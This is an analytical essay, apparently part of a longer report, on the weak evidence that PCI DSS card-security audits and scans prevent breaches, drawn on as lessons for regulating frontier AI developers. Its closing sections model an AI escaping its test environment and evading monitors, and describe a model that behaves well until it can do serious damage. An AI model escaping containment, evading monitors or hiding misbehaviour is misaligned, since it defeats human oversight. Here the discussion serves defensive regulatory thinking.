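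| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023, only one company in seven still had every required control in place. This measure is harsh because a single lapse counts as failure. The version of PCI DSS then in force had 252 detailed requirements, so a company with an independent 99.5% chance of meeting each one would have only about a 28% chance of meeting them all (0.995^252 ≈ 0.28). The average share of missing controls is a fairer measure. It was lower in 2023 than in 2019, even though only about half as many companies had every control in place.

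The sample is also small and unusual. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 63 companies in 2023 and 34 in 2022. Even if the 63 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%. All of the companies had hired an outside assessor, so the figures leave out small merchants that fill in a questionnaire instead. Verizon does not claim that the sample represents all companies. It suggests that preparing for version 4.0 distracted many companies in 2023. Verizon also sells advice on staying compliant.

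In 2023, only 52.4% of companies met all of Requirement 6, on secure systems and software, the second-worst result of any requirement. Fewer companies met the rules on patching (75.4%) than those on developing secure software (86.2%) or dealing with common coding vulnerabilities (84.6%). The largest gap in the standard, 38.5%, was for vulnerability scans, which companies must repeat every quarter. Companies seem most likely to fall behind on recurring tasks. But development may look better partly because assessors check it largely through documents and interviews, which makes lapses harder to see.

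Verizon finds that most companies do only what the standard explicitly requires, and that some maintain their controls only when an assessment is near. A frontier developer with the same habit could have its controls in order for each annual assessment but let them lapse before training its most dangerous model.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

A certificate should at least show that a company complied on the day it passed. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) tested whether the automated scans that online merchants must pass meet this standard. The researchers built a realistic online shop with 35 planted flaws and ordered scans from six commercial services. Six of the flaws concerned stored data, such as keeping card verification codes, which the rules forbid, and external scans cannot detect these. The scans were supposed to cover the other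 29, and the rules required the shop to fix 26 of those before passing.

Each scanner first examined the shop with all its flaws. The researchers then fixed only what that scanner required, ordered another scan, and recorded which flaws remained when the shop was certified.

| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (same technology) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
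| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified an online shop that still had major flaws. None detected either of the two SQL injection flaws in the login pages, although each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Scanner 2, the best of them, misclassified a feature for switching currencies as an injection flaw. A real merchant would have had to change that harmless code to get the certificate, and would still have had both real flaws.

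Scanning companies miss flaws partly for technical reasons, but some passed flaws they had found. Four detected that the shop's database was open to the internet and certified the shop anyway. Better technology wouldn't prevent that. A scanning company that refuses to certify its customers may lose them, as a strict assessor may.

The paper reports in its abstract that all six scanners broke the Council's scanning guidelines, but in its results section that five did. Those five certified the shop despite detecting flaws that they should have treated as failures. The other, Scanner 2, made the researchers fix everything it detected but missed seven flaws that the shop was supposed to fix, which may be why the abstract includes it.

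Rahaman and colleagues did not test on-site audits. An assessor who can read the login page's code has a much better chance of spotting an injection flaw than a scanner does, so the experiment doesn't show that audits of large merchants are equally poor. But most merchants rely on scans and a questionnaire instead, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant questionnaire.

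The Council tests scanning companies on its own sites before approving them. It told the researchers that it keeps changing those tests to stop companies from gaming them, and that it warns or removes scanners after customers complain. The four approved scanners had presumably passed, so a regulator of AI auditors shouldn't rely on tests given before approval. It could instead repeat this experiment by building a mock AI developer with planted faults, such as reward code that can read a model's reasoning, and sending in auditors who don't know what the faults are.

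### What the 1,203 real shops show

Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 checks that were safe to run on live websites against 1,203 real online shops. They found at least one violation at 94% of the shops, and at 86% they found a violation for which the shop should have lost its certificate.

The second figure has two weaknesses. Because banks require a scan, the researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed one, but they couldn't confirm this. One item also accounts for much of the total, because 63% of the shops loaded scripts from other websites without checking that nobody had altered them. Even without that item, at least 43% of the shops would have failed, because that many had two or more disqualifying flaws. Some flaws were basic. About 14% of the shops didn't move visitors to an encrypted connection, and 5% left a database port open to the internet.

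Scanners may have wrongly passed these shops, banks may not have read the scan reports, or the shops may have changed something after their last scan. The remedies would differ, but customers' card numbers are equally exposed in each case.

### Hannaford, Heartland and Target

Several companies have lost card data during or soon after an assessment that they passed. *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, describes the clearest case. On 27 February 2008, the grocery chain Hannaford learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, and the next day it received its certificate of compliance. The thieves had installed software on servers at every store to copy the data from each card's magnetic stripe as customers paid.

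Heartland, a large payment processor, passed its audit in April 2008, according to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009). In January 2009 it announced that thieves had broken into its systems, and Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* dates the break-in to 2008. The trade publication Electronic Payments International reported that Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies and planned to put it on probation for two years after recertification. Heartland returned to the list in May 2009 and later agreed to pay up to $60 million to the banks that issued the affected Visa cards.

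Target also had a record of compliance at the time of the 2013 theft, which Rahaman and colleagues attribute to insecure practices inside the retailer's network.

These cases show that certified companies can still be breached, but they don't show that certification is worthless. Visa told the committee that about 90% of large American merchants had validated their compliance. If certification halved the yearly risk of a breach, from 2% to 1%, then among 1,000 merchants, 900 of them certified, one would expect nine breaches a year at certified merchants and two at the others. More than 80% of the breached merchants would be certified, even though certification had halved their risk.

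### The claim that no compliant company was breached

The card industry responded to such cases by disputing that the breached companies had been compliant. In March 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said that investigators had found no breached company to be "in compliance with PCI DSS at the time of the breach" (Visa, 2009). The blog post *Visa Security Summit Opens with No Sympathy for Heartland* points out that Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, had both claimed to be compliant. Later that month, Visa's head of fraud control, Joseph Majka, and the Council's general manager, Bob Russo, told Congress much the same as Richey.

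The claim may be true, but it is hard to see what could refute it. An investigator already knows that a breach occurred and needs to find only one lapse among hundreds of requirements. In 2023, assessors who were not investigating a theft found at least one lapse at 86% of the companies in Verizon's sample. If thieves had picked ten such companies at random, the chance that all ten had a lapse would be 0.857^10 ≈ 21%, so finding that every victim was non-compliant would mean little.

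Ten non-compliant victims out of ten would mean far more if most companies were fully compliant. In 2016 only 44.6% of companies had a lapse, so the chance that ten companies picked at random would all have one was about 0.03% (0.446^10). The same result would then be good evidence that compliant companies are safer, provided somebody had inspected companies without thefts just as closely. An investigator explaining a known theft will almost certainly look harder than an assessor on a routine visit.

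Broad requirements make the claim even harder to disprove. The standard requires companies to monitor their networks, so if a thief goes unnoticed for months, an investigator can easily conclude that the monitoring was inadequate. On that reasoning, no compliant company could ever suffer a long, undetected breach. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, asked Russo in writing exactly how Heartland had failed to comply. Russo didn't name a requirement that Heartland had broken. He compared compliance to a feature film, in which a company must comply in every frame, and cited a finding that 95% of breached organisations lacked effective monitoring.

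Russo's main point, that a company can pass one month and lapse the next, is fair, and Verizon's figures support it. But it doesn't explain the Hannaford breach, because the thieves were already inside when Hannaford received its certificate. Either the certificate was wrong or complying with the rules didn't keep the thieves out.

Majka made a more testable claim, that gaps in the required controls were major contributors to every breach Visa had reviewed. An investigator with no ties to the card brands could trace a thief's route and check at each step whether a required control would have stopped him. The Heartland breach would be a good test. Clarke said it involved data in transit on non-public networks, where the standard didn't require encryption. Michael Jones, who ran technology at the retailer Michaels, said encryption would have made the thieves' software harmless. Russo answered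 that other provisions should have stopped the theft or at least given a warning, which a published investigation could have checked.

A fairer test of the general claim would be to give assessors the records of breached and unbreached companies without telling them which were which. If they found many more lapses at the breached companies, compliance would probably be doing some good.

### Did the standard reduce fraud?

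At the hearing, Clarke asked for hard evidence that the standard had reduced breaches or fraud. Russo said the Council didn't keep statistics on breaches, and Majka said nobody knew how many the standard had prevented. In a later written answer, Russo argued that evidence for any standard has to be inferential, and pointed out that fraud rates were at historic lows while card use was growing. Sixteen years after the hearing, Mitch and colleagues at RAND still had too little public data to rank security regimes by results.

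Fraud rates are a poor measure of PCI DSS because so much else changed. The clearest example is the introduction of chip cards, which are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe. Clarke quotes UK Payments Association figures showing that losses on transactions fell by 67% after British banks began to introduce chips, from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. But counterfeit-card fraud against British customers rose by 46% between 2006 and 2007, because criminals used the copied cards in countries without chips.

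The United States adopted chip cards late. A speaker at a February 2014 hearing said that the country had 47% of the world's card-fraud losses but only 30% of the transactions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). PCI DSS applied in both Europe and America, so the text of the standard can't explain that difference. Uneven compliance might explain some of it, but the continued use of magnetic stripes in the United States is the more obvious explanation.

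Tokenization, which replaces the card number with a temporary substitute during a payment, also makes stolen data less useful, as do the systems that banks and card brands use to block suspicious payments. All of these could reduce fraud even if merchants' security didn't improve. Online shopping can increase fraud, because a chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website. Fraud could therefore rise even if the standard was working.

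Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified merchants would be better, but the two groups differ in other ways. Large merchants are more likely to be audited and are more attractive to thieves, which makes audits look less effective. Companies that care about security are more likely to comply and tend to hire better staff, which makes compliance look more effective than it is.

The card brands' thresholds offer a way to test whether assessments reduce breaches. Merchants with slightly more than six million Visa transactions a year normally need a full assessment, while those with slightly fewer can fill in a questionnaire. Merchants just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be similar, so a clear difference in their breach rates would probably come from the assessment. Acquirers track which merchants comply, and Visa learns of many breaches, so together they should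 have most of the necessary data. An AI regulator could collect such data from the start, but there are too few frontier developers for it to make this comparison.

### What the standard's defenders can claim

The best argument for the standard concerns stored data. Majka told the House Committee on Homeland Security that merchants used to keep forbidden data for years, so one break-in could give a thief five years' worth. Visa campaigned to make them delete it, and the standard forbids keeping it. The benefit is clear without statistics, because thieves can't steal stored data from merchants who don't keep it. Hannaford's thieves got around the rule by copying data as customers paid, but a thief who does that gets only the cards used while his software is running.

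Defenders also argue that the rules raised the minimum level of security. According to Majka, thieves usually got in by simple methods that the standard already addressed. Many small merchants would probably never have installed a firewall or changed a default password if their bank hadn't insisted, and a company missing 4.5% of its controls still has the rest in place.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* responds to falling compliance with a weaker defence, that the Council's standards help businesses that implement and maintain them properly. This claim is almost as hard to refute as Visa's. But a standard that most companies can't maintain for a year is itself flawed, even if every requirement in it is sensible.

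Critics at the 2009 hearing accepted that the standard did some good but questioned its cost. The largest merchants could spend up to $18 million a year to comply. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation called the standard "little more than an elaborate patch" and said that some merchants had to replace good security programmes with ones that met the rules but weren't necessarily better. His members wanted to keep only an authorisation code for each sale, rather than card numbers that could be stolen. Clarke thought that millions of businesses treated the standard as all they had to do, when it should have been a minimum.

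The standard probably prevented many careless losses, especially of stored data, but nobody can say how many. Chips and tokenization protect customers more fundamentally, because they work even when a merchant fails an audit.

### Learning from thefts and from disasters

Card thefts are common enough that the Council can learn from them. In 2007 investigators reported that insecure wireless networks were central to several breaches, which showed that the original rules were inadequate. The Council discussed the problem with merchants, banks and assessors, changed the wireless requirements in version 1.2 in October 2008, and then had a group of member organisations write a guide to meeting them.

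Researchers can also measure whether a rule works when the harm it targets is frequent. Suppose 2,000 merchants follow a new rule and 2,000 similar ones don't, and the rule cuts the yearly risk of theft from 2% to 1%. After one year, one would expect about 20 thefts in the first group and 40 in the second, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

Suppose that five AI developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a rule would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^50 ≈ 61% without the rule and 0.995^50 ≈ 78% with it. Because this is the likely result either way, it would be weak evidence that the rule worked. The models would also have changed completely by then. A regulator needs to learn which rules are inadequate before a catastrophe happens.

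Some AI harms, such as leaks of customers' data or agents deleting files, happen often enough to be counted. Rules against those can improve much as the card rules did. For the gravest harms, the best substitute for such counts may be near-misses, in which one safeguard fails but another prevents serious damage. The test environments found in 2026 to have a route to the internet are examples. Each incident revealed a specific mistake that other developers could look for in their own systems.

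Near-misses can also help estimate the risk of something worse. Suppose a harmful escape happens only if a model tries to leave its test environment (a 1 in 10 chance), the network fails to contain it (1 in 20) and the monitor misses it (1 in 50). If these events are independent, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000. But a model clever enough to find a hole in the network may also be good at evading monitors. If the monitor misses half of the models that get out, the risk rises to 1 in 400. Developers therefore need to study incidents in which two safeguards failed together, which are rarer and more informative than single failures.

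Raw counts of near-misses can mislead, because a developer that looks harder finds more. Suppose one developer's monitor catches 90% of planted misbehaviour and reports 18 real cases, while another's catches 30% and reports nine. If each monitor catches real misbehaviour at the same rate as planted misbehaviour, the first developer had about 20 cases and the second about 30. A regulator that compared only the reported counts would reward the developer with the worse monitor. Penalties for honest reports would have a similar effect, which is why American aviation authorities give some protection to pilots who promptly report their own mistakes.

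Near-misses are least useful for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage. Such a model might never trip an alarm or test a barrier, so its record would look the same as a safe model's. A new ability could also cause harm the first time anyone uses it, before any smaller accident to learn from.
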